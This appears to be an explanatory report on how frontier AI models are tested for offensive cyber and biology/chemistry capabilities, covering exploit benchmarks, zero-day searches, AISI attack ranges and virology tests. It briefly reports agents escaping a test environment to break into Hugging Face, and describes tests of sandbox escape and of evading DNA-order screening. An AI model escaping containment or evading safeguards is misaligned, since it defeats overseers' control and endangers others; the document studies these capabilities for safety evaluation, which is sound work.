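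OpenAI's newer tests avoid contamination by using private material. For SRE-Bench, testers compiled 19 privately written programs into 262 versions and removed the source code, and the model has to work out how each version functions. With four attempts at each, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%, so Astra has almost saturated a test that OpenAI had only just added. Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges based on software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain its own models, and all but one of the flaws involved are zero-days. Astra solved 10 of the challenges and Sol solved one.

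### ExploitGym

ExploitGym is much larger than ExploitBench and has stricter scoring. Researchers at UC Berkeley created it with OpenAI and other AI developers. It has 869 challenges: 502 in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel. The model starts with more help, because it receives an input that already triggers the flaw. It must turn this input into an exploit that runs code on a separate target machine and retrieves a secret string generated for that run. It gets no credit for partial progress, and a second model checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

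The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which is about 368 of the 869 challenges. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* calls ExploitBench the harder test because more of the browser's defences stay on and the model gets less information. Yet Astra scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench, at least partly because its marking, unlike ExploitGym's, lets a model succeed by using a different flaw that it remembers.

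Small changes in the set-up also affect the scores. In the same post, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did best on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns, and that its lead shrank when the limit rose to 600. In June, Neowin reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym. In August, OpenAI said that its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, had scored higher, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). But in November OpenAI published a score of 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The test conditions must have changed, probably because OpenAI adopted a version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout. That version also makes it harder for a model to escape the test, as agents did in July when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

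### How Anthropic searches for zero-days

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic regularly tested its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that feeds software random inputs to find crashes. Each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters the programs. Anthropic graded the worst crash the model caused on five tiers, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control of what the program does next at tier 5.

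Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest tiers and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest tiers, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5, all in fully patched software. It caused a little more than twice as many crashes as the older models at the lowest tiers, but the larger change was at tier 5, which the older models never reached. Mythos Preview still reached that tier in only ten of 7,000 runs.

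Anthropic then shifted its attention to zero-days, mainly to avoid contamination. Nobody has reported these flaws, so the model cannot have memorised them from its training data. It can still draw on standard techniques and what it has read about similar flaws. Carlini and colleagues say that the techniques in Mythos Preview's exploits were well understood, and that most human attackers also reuse known methods. Testing on zero-days therefore reveals little about whether the model can invent a new kind of attack.

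For these searches, Anthropic uses the same simple set-up of a sealed-off computer and a one-paragraph request. A copy of the model first rates each of the program's files from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet or checks users' logins might get a 5. Anthropic starts with the highest-rated files and gives each copy of the model a different one, so that hundreds of copies do not all find the same flaw.

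Each copy of the model reads the code, guesses where a mistake might be, and runs the program to test the guess, repeating this as needed. It then reports whether it found a flaw and, if so, includes steps to reproduce it and a demonstration exploit.

A tool called AddressSanitizer then confirms the memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. It detects these errors as the program runs, so an imaginary flaw cannot be mistaken for a real one. Another copy of the model filters out the trivial reports, and Anthropic sends the most serious findings to professional security contractors, who check them by hand before the company tells the software's maintainers.

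### What Mythos Preview found

The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that researchers have tested heavily with random inputs. Anthropic thinks this flaw would be hard to exploit, so finding a flaw does not always mean being able to use it in an attack. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also found other flaws.

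The strongest result came from FreeBSD, another operating system. After several hours with no human help beyond the initial request, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of a server running FreeBSD's file-sharing service. An independent security company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

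Mythos Preview also failed against some targets. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, it found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them remotely. When it started with an ordinary user account on the machine, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws. It also found a flaw in software that separates customers' virtual machines from the computers they run on, but it could not write a working exploit for it. In some of the browser attacks, Anthropic's staff worked with the model to make the exploits more severe, so those results do not show what it could do alone.

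Mythos Preview's exploits were cheap compared with paying an expert for weeks of work. It built one of its more complicated Linux exploits, which used publicly known flaws, in under a day for less than $2,000.

### How much outsiders can check

Anthropic claimed thousands of further flaws of high or critical severity. In April 2026 outsiders could check very few of them, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws and publishing details of the rest would have helped attackers. The best evidence for the total is the contractors' review of 198 reports. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%.

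From this, Carlini and colleagues estimate that they have found more than a thousand critical flaws, if the rest of the findings hold up equally well. That is far from certain, because Anthropic sends its most severe findings to the contractors, so the 198 they reviewed may not be typical of the thousands that nobody has reviewed. The contractors' agreement with the model would also mean less if they saw its rating before giving their own. The review is good evidence that the model can judge severity, but weaker evidence for the total number of critical flaws.

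For some of the secret findings, Anthropic published a hash, a short string that a mathematical function computes from a document. Nobody can recover the document from its hash, and practically no one can create a different document with the same hash. Anthropic promised to release each document no later than 135 days after telling the maintainers about the flaw. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic had that document in April.

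Until then, a hash proves almost nothing about the document's contents. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could be empty. Even after publication, the hash confirms only when the document existed. Readers still have to test the exploit to know that it works, and trust Anthropic that the model wrote it without help. The hashes also cover only 15 documents, so they cannot confirm a claim about thousands of flaws.

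Anthropic gives several reasons for concentrating on memory errors. Critical software is often written in programming languages that allow them, experts have already removed the easy ones, and Anthropic's team knows the field well. The errors are also easy to verify. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, all of them proved to be real.

The evidence is much weaker for logic flaws than for memory errors, though an attacker may find either kind just as useful. In a logic flaw, a program makes no forbidden memory access but does something its designers did not intend, such as letting in a user who has not logged in. No tool can confirm these flaws automatically, because that would require knowing what the designers intended. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found many of them, including ways around login checks, but it gave few specifics because hardly any had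 been patched at the time.

Confirmation from a program's maintainers is more convincing than hashes or contractors, because maintainers know the software and have no reason to fix a flaw that does not exist. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that an attacker could combine to escape the browser's sandbox. Google fixed the problem and gave it the public identifier CVE-2026-15903.

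### OpenAI's tests on hardened software

OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find zero-days in well-defended software and exploit them without human direction. It gave Astra the source code for a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, along with standard research tools, web access and a goal.

According to OpenAI, Astra had a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts supervising the test then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public version, which took another 12 hours. The finished exploit escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. In the operating-system test, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control in less than 12 hours.

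These results come closer to a real attack than the Firefox experiment, because the final browser exploit worked with the sandbox on. The experts noticed that the first target was too easy and set a new one, but they did not tell Astra how to beat the defences that the first target lacked. Outsiders can check less here than in Anthropic's case. To protect users whose systems may still lack patches, OpenAI has withheld the product names, configurations and methods. Its two accounts of the operating-system test also differ. The post *Path to Astra* says that the model combined several flaws into one attack, while the system card, published two days later, says that it used one of the flaws it had found.

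In November 2026 OpenAI gave selected customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with further training in security work. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, six points above Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla's engineers had already searched the browser with several generations of leading models, so the easier flaws had probably been found already.

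The Linux results are larger but rely more on OpenAI's own claims. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) says that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same testing system. Of the 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI had reported 304 critical findings to the maintainers when it announced the results. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* explains that the exploits give full control to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine. An attacker without an account would first need to gain that level of access.

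In OpenAI's comparison on RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, failing just one, which implies a set of 20. Astra completed none because it refused them all, even with Daybreak Blue access, so the comparison doesn't measure how much more able GPT-6 Cyber is. ExploitGym gives a better idea of the difference in ability, which is much smaller there.

### Real systems under fixed conditions

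Finding zero-days is strong evidence that a model is dangerous but a poor way to compare models. The outcome depends on which program the testers choose, when they search it, what tools they provide, and luck. Once they report a flaw, they can't use it again as a fresh test. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* also notes that a flaw in the code may be harmless in practice, for instance because nobody runs the affected part or an attacker's data never reaches it.

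With FrontierCyber, Irregular tries to combine real targets with the repeatability of an ordinary benchmark. The targets include phones, routers, databases and online services, with their normal defences switched on where the set-up allows. Irregular fixes the starting point, the tools, the budget and the goal, which might be to read the contacts on a phone through its browser. It does not plant a flaw or tell the model where to look. The model proves success by recovering a hidden string that it can reach only by achieving the goal. Some challenges use older software with known flaws, and Irregular marks these separately because they test exploitation rather than discovery.

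Because Irregular plants no flaws, it cannot be sure beforehand that a challenge has a solution. It estimates difficulty from factors such as the programming language, how closely experts have already examined the code, the defences, and the number of steps an attack would probably need. It then sorts the challenges into four difficulty bands and checks the estimates against how models perform.

Irregular also looks for partial progress. In one example, testers install an app with a unique name on a phone. A model working through the phone's browser should not be able to detect which apps are installed. If the name appears in its output, the model has probably found an unknown flaw, even if it never reaches the goal.

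Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular tested both models on the same snapshot of the suite because the challenges change over time.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better in every band except Elite, but the bands do not match how difficult the models found the challenges. Astra solved a larger share of Hard challenges than Medium ones, and Sol's success rate rose slightly from Easy to Hard. Irregular warns that its prediction for any single challenge may be wrong and that readers should consider the suite as a whole. The overall rise from 34 to 86 is therefore more reliable than a claim that Astra has reached a particular level of difficulty.

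Astra solved none of the Elite challenges, but this is weak evidence of a limit because there were only seven. If Astra had a 35% chance of solving each one, its chance of failing all seven would be 0.65⁷, or about 5%. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with a success rate much above 35%, but quite compatible with 10% or 20%.

Astra's successes on FrontierCyber included zero-days in a widely used database system and in a current mobile phone. It also took control of a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed another exploit to escape it. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI's experts reported success against both a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's tests concentrated on two targets, with up to 64 subagents and many hours for each,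 which may explain the difference. The two companies may also define "hardened" differently. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI keeps the products and their settings secret.

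## Can the model carry out an attack on a whole network?

A working exploit usually gives an attacker access to one computer, and often not the one they want. They then have to map the network, collect logins, move from machine to machine and gain more control. A model that can do each step separately may still fail at the whole attack chain, because it also has to decide what to try next, keep track of what it has learned, and notice when something has gone wrong.

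Small failure rates also compound over a long chain of steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model succeeds at each one 95% of the time. If any failure ends the attack, the model's chance of finishing is 0.95³², or about 19%. If the model instead detects each failure and can retry once with the same odds, its success rate per step rises to 99.75% and its chance of finishing to 92%. The ability to recover from mistakes can therefore matter more than a slightly lower error rate.

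Irregular tests models on both short tasks and long attack scenarios, and the same model can score very differently on the two. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on short network-attack tasks and 85% on short tasks about finding and exploiting flaws. It averaged only 27% on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long scenarios in which a model has to plan an attack, adapt it and recover from failures. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both groups of short tasks, where Sol's scores had left little room for improvement, and 59% on CyScenarioBench, more than double Sol's average. Astra also solved a CyScenarioBench scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before.

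### How a cyber range measures a chain

In AISI's first cyber ranges, experts connected simulated computers and services into a network and arranged flaws in it so that each stage of the attack led to the next. The attacker started with access to the network, so completing the attack does not show that a model could get in from outside, for example by tricking an employee into giving up a password.

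Testers set an objective they can check, such as taking control of a particular machine. They also divide the route to it into steps and count how many the model completes. Before April 2026 no model had finished either of AISI's first two ranges, so pass-or-fail scoring would have given every model the same score. Testers run repeated attempts to measure how reliable the model is, and they limit the number of tokens it can use in each attempt.

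### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI found that, with 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. The best run up to then, at any token budget, completed 22 steps, or 69%. But AISI estimated that those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%.

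Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint doubled the number of successes to 6. The same article reports 3 successes in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whereas Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 in 10. With so few attempts, a difference of one success could easily be due to chance.

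Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system, has only seven steps but was harder for models to finish. The most recent models in AISI's February comparison averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none got past the third. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

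### The cyber time horizon

Steps in different ranges vary too much in difficulty to serve as a common unit. AISI therefore also measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's cyber time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. If a model solves 95% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 50% of twelve-hour tasks, its horizon is four hours. The model itself may finish a four-hour task much sooner or take longer.

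AISI has revised its estimate of how fast models are improving. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends across several fields, said that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. By the time of Mythos Preview, AISI put the doubling time for the cyber horizon at roughly five months, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. A two-hour horizon would grow to about 5.7 hours in a year if it doubled every eight months, and to about 10.6 hours if it doubled every five.

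The newest models are hard to place on this scale because testers have too few long tasks. To find a model's 80% horizon, they need tasks on which it succeeds less than 80% of the time. AISI has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks, and Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks in AISI's advanced suite, while Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. A somewhat better model would exceed 80% even on those tasks. Testers could then conclude only that the model's horizon is longer than the tasks in the suite.

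The horizon also depends on the token budget, and estimates of how long people take are uncertain for long tasks. AISI first estimated that The Last Ones would take an expert 14 hours, then raised the estimate to about 20. That revision alone equals half a doubling of the horizon, or two to three months of progress at AISI's faster rate.

### Zero Energy

AISI responded to the rapid improvement by building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the American security company SpecterOps, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Unlike the two earlier ranges, it has no planted route to the objective. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design and found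 no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes a network with three separately managed parts, for corporate, management and research systems. The network's defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and endpoint protection, software on each machine that tries to detect and block attacks.

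The model starts on a computer with common security-testing tools and a network connection, but it has no login for the company's systems. It has to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part and prove it by recovering the hash of an administrator's password. AISI gives the model no other guidance and no internet access.

On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that both models had solved the range in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security gives the median times.

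| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem ended another GPT-6 Astra run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The headline gives the fastest time, and a typical run took about three times as long.

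AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, yet both Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. Only time and cost now separate the two Astras on this test, so it is a poor way to rank the strongest models. All 23 successes were on the same network, so they show that these models can reliably break into that network but are much weaker evidence of what share of other hardened networks the models could break into.

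The models' methods may matter more than their success rate. According to AISI, the models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the hardened services, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges, where experts had arranged the flaws into a chain. In Zero Energy, the models found routes that AISI had not built in.

### The router mistake and other caveats

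One of those routes existed because AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services directly from their starting computer. AISI had intended them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. The models still had no logins, but AISI says they effectively started from "a position of assumed compromise", as if an intruder had already got past the outer defences.

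Because of the mistake, Zero Energy did not test whether the models could get in from outside. The mistake alone doesn't explain the rest of the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range and the models still had to get from those internal services to control of the research systems. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to run tests from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. This would show how much of the attack the mistake let the models skip.

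Some of the network's protections were also missing or out of date. AISI had turned off a group of Windows defences, including Credential Guard, which protects login secrets, because they did not work well in the simulation. Attackers often use stolen logins to move through a network, so this may have made the task easier. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, which left some flaws that a company that installs updates promptly would have fixed.

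The range also differed from a real company's network in ways that could make it either easier or harder to attack. It was small and entirely on-premises, whereas most organisations also use cloud services for logins and security. It had no real users and none of the old systems that accumulate in a large organisation. A bigger network gives an attacker more to search through, but careless users and neglected systems give them more ways in. The objective was also narrow, because recovering a password hash shows that the model gained control of the research systems, but not that it could find the valuable files, copy them out or cause lasting damage.

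AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so a member of the public using either model would first have to get past those safeguards. An open-weight model would not have that barrier, because anyone can download and modify it. AISI's reporting suggests that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months, and the NCSC expects open models to have cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. That forecast is uncertain. When AISI reported a lag of about five months, it warned that its finding did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

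### Do ranges overstate or understate the danger?

The best argument that ranges overstate the danger is that they have no active defenders. Zero Energy's endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts, disconnected machines or reset passwords. A model could set off an alarm, fail and try something else without losing its access. In a guarded network, defenders might respond to the same alarm by ending the attack. The 92% in the earlier example depends on the model being able to try again, which defenders can prevent.

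On Irregular's short tasks, GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in two of the three groups, but in the third, evasion, the two scored almost the same, at 52% and 51%. Astra's higher scores on long scenarios are therefore weak evidence that it has become better at evasion.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, accepts this limit in the agency's companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as writing that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

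However, many organisations do not have such a team watching at all hours. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would finish before 10 a.m. on Saturday. Diario TI reports that Haigh thinks attacks like these would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. He also thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, and that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some UK companies' networks on their own.

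Ranges may understate the danger because AISI's models worked alone, while a criminal group could have an experienced person suggest ideas, stop unproductive work and supply stolen logins. AISI did not measure how much the models would help such a person. It says a better scaffold or a larger budget could also improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". The models had already succeeded in every completed run, so greater ability could show up only as faster and cheaper attacks, or on a harder range.

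Both arguments are sound because they are about different questions. AISI's results are a lower bound on what the models can do in a network like this one when no one responds, but not on their success against a defended company, where they might do worse. For a developer deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, what the model can do when no one responds matters more, and the evidence from Zero Energy is strong. To estimate how many real attacks would succeed, testers would need to put defenders in the range and end a run when the defenders catch the model. The changes Mathur describes for the next version of Zero Energy do not include this.

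## Can the model help with dangerous biology or chemistry?

Cyber testers can let a model attack a computer they own, but testers in biology and chemistry can't have a model help build a real weapon, because that would create the danger they are trying to prevent. Instead, they give the model harmless tasks that require the same knowledge or skill as one step of a weapon project, such as explaining why a virus experiment failed or predicting how mutations change a human protein.

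OpenAI assumes that the novices in its High threshold would struggle most with laboratory work, because they would lack tacit knowledge (practical skills that people learn on the job and rarely write down) and would not know why an experiment had failed. For the experts in its Critical threshold, OpenAI assumes that the obstacles include thinking of a new threat and designing the pathogen. If either assumption is wrong, a test based on it can accurately measure the ability it targets and still miss the danger.

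### Question sets

SecureBio tests models with its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and OpenAI uses it too. Virologists who had or were pursuing PhDs wrote the test's 322 questions and reviewed each other's work. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, because a question with four statements has 16 possible answers and one with ten has 1,024.

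Experts also find the test hard. SecureBio gives an expert baseline of 21.6%, and OpenAI cites an average of 22.1% for the 36 virologists SecureBio recruited, who answered questions in their own specialities. In SecureBio's pre-release tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same.

The all-or-nothing scoring makes the gap between experts and models look larger than the difference in their knowledge. Suppose a question has seven statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 80% of the time. The virologist would get all seven right 21% of the time (0.8⁷). A model that judges each statement correctly 93% of the time would get all seven right 60% of the time (0.93⁷). This calculation treats the statements as independent, which the real ones are not, but it shows how a moderate advantage on single statements can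 nearly triple the score.

SecureBio also has a second version, VCT-v2, which is harder to solve through shortcuts such as clues in the wording. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on that version, so shortcuts probably do not explain its result. Scores had already risen from 43.8% for the best model in the original VCT study to 52.0% for an OpenAI checkpoint that SecureBio tested later. That checkpoint outscored every expert who had taken the test, so gains since then have added little to the comparison between models and people.

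The VCT covers methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses. SecureBio excluded general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. A high score therefore shows that a model can troubleshoot methods a weapons project might need, but not that it knows how to make a particular weapon or that a person following its advice could carry out the work.

SecureBio's other question sets do not show the same steady improvement. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, GPT-6 Astra scored 65.9% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.5%. On World-Class Biology, which covers highly specialised knowledge, OpenAI first published a score of 61.6% for GPT-6 Astra, against 67.6% for Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI later lowered GPT-6 Astra's score to 59.2%, because it had been able to search the web and the other models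 had not. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra on the pathogen test but lower on World-Class Biology and a molecular biology test.

### OpenAI's four High tests

OpenAI uses the VCT as one of four tests for its High threshold. The other three also cover laboratory work that has gone wrong or that depends on experience.

| Test | Questions | Expert level used as threshold | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as successes |
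|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322, choosing all true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 short answers about published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 multiple-choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short answers about unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

For three of the tests, the threshold is the score of an expert who did better than about 80% of the group. For the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI bases the threshold on the experts' most common answer to each question. A group's most common answer is usually more accurate than a typical member's, so this threshold is probably the hardest to reach.

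GPT-6 Astra did worse on ProtocolQA, which uses published procedures, than on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished ones, while the experts did better on ProtocolQA. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves, changed several steps of any that came from a publication, then introduced mistakes and described the failed results. If GPT-6 Astra had relied mainly on remembering published procedures, it should have done better on ProtocolQA. Its TroubleshootingBench score is therefore better evidence of real troubleshooting ability, although twelve experts is a small group from which to set a threshold.

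The tacit-knowledge score depends heavily on how OpenAI counts refusals, but a later release narrows the range of possible scores. GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI offers only to approved organisations, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. According to Infobae, it refused 9.4% of the questions on this test, compared with 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%, or 85.0% with refusals counted as successes.

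Those percentages correspond to 47 and 51 of the 60 questions, and the expert level is 48. Since the two models share the same weights, GPT-6 Astra's underlying ability on this test is probably close to that of the experts as a group. The 90% figure was too high because it included credit for questions the model didn't answer and would have got wrong.

Three of the four adjusted scores are above their thresholds, so OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology and chemistry. It calls this a precaution and says that laboratory studies with people could change the conclusion. OpenAI may retire the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because models are close to saturating them.

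### Agentic tasks

A question set tests one decision at a time, while an agentic test gives the model a longer task to do with tools, so early mistakes affect later steps. For example, SecureBio's ReproBAIT gives a model the scientific papers behind a published biological AI tool and asks it to rebuild the tool. A score of 100% means the model's version performs as well as the original.

The variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% on the tasks, so some of its versions worked better than the originals. GPT-6 Astra had averaged 83% over six tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol 69%. These scores are relative to finished research rather than to a person doing the same task. Rebuilding a tool is also easier than inventing it, because the papers describe the method. ReproBAIT shows that a model can take over skilled computational work, but it does not test whether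 the model can choose a useful research goal or make anything in a laboratory.

Companies that make DNA to order check customers' requests for dangerous sequences. SecureBio's Advanced Screening Evasion test measures whether a model could get such a request past the checking software. SecureBio grades both the quality of the model's strategy and whether the result gets through. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.6% without biological safeguards. Later scores were almost unchanged, at 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 69.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

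GPT-6 Astra gave the first answer that SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both criteria. After reviewing it, however, SecureBio's experts had doubts about its efficiency and reliability and could not say whether it would work in practice. The test also covers only the software stage, so an attacker would still have to order the DNA, receive it and turn it into something that works.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, describes ABC-Bench, a benchmark that compares AI agents with human experts. Every agent tested did better than the median expert at designing DNA fragments, getting past screening, and writing instructions for laboratory robots. Researchers then ran three of the robot scripts, which an older OpenAI model had written, and the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequences. This is one of the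 few results that go from a model's output to a physical product, though assembling DNA is routine in biology.

Sequitur Research tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI on a longer, simulated laboratory process. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its first findings (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the same system card, that Sequitur found large improvements. A simulation can show whether a model plans the work in a sensible order and responds to results, but it cannot include problems its designers did not think of, and unexpected problems are much of what makes laboratory work difficult.

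### Written plans and sessions with specialists

Testers can also ask for a complete plan and have specialists judge whether it would work. This reveals mistakes that short questions miss, such as two steps that are each correct but do not fit together. Chan and colleagues describe a RAND exercise that measured uplift by comparing the viability of attack plans that people produced with or without a language model. There was no statistically significant difference. When a model writes the plan alone, the natural comparison is a plan by a human specialist.

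The weakness of this method is that nobody carries out the plan. A specialist grading it can spot a known mistake, but may accept a plausible step that would fail in practice or reject an unfamiliar one that would succeed. Specialists are likely to be least reliable on the most original plans, which matter most for novel weapons.

In an open-ended session, specialists can ask follow-up questions, press the model on a vague answer, and pursue a topic that no test designer thought of. SecureBio's virologists did this with the pre-release variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, testing both the models' knowledge of high-risk subjects and how readily they answered. Because the specialists compare the model with their own knowledge rather than a fixed baseline, another specialist might reach a different verdict.

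Sessions like these provide some of the only direct evidence on whether a model can come up with a new threat. According to thezvi, two leading experts found GPT-6.2 Astra weak overall at this. Two people's opinions cannot rule out the ability, but OpenAI thinks coming up with a new threat is one of the obstacles an expert attacker would face, and the question sets do not measure it.

### Designing something new

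To test for the Critical threshold, OpenAI gives the model some of the measurements from real experiments and has it predict the rest. Three of the four tasks use unpublished results from outside scientists, so the model's training data cannot have included the answers. Where OpenAI tested both the ordinary GPT-6 Astra and a helpful-only variant, the table shows the better result.

| Task | Measure | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
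|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy package their contents | Agreement in ranking; 1 is perfect | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | Fit to the results; 1 is perfect | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which viruses can enter which cells | Combined score; higher is better | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves alongside its host's DNA | Prediction error; lower is better | 9.40 | 12.58 |

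GPT-6 Astra missed all four thresholds, and on the first task it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. A simple baseline using a freely available protein model scored 0.288, so both models added a good deal to what that tool can do alone.

OpenAI argues that low scores are informative because the tasks are easier than real design. In the protein task, for example, the model receives about half of the measurements and only has to fill in the rest. If it can't do that well, it probably can't design a dangerous protein from scratch. The argument is reasonable for that one obstacle, provided that OpenAI got the model to perform as well as it can. It is less convincing for the exact thresholds, which OpenAI says are difficult to set. OpenAI based the last three thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

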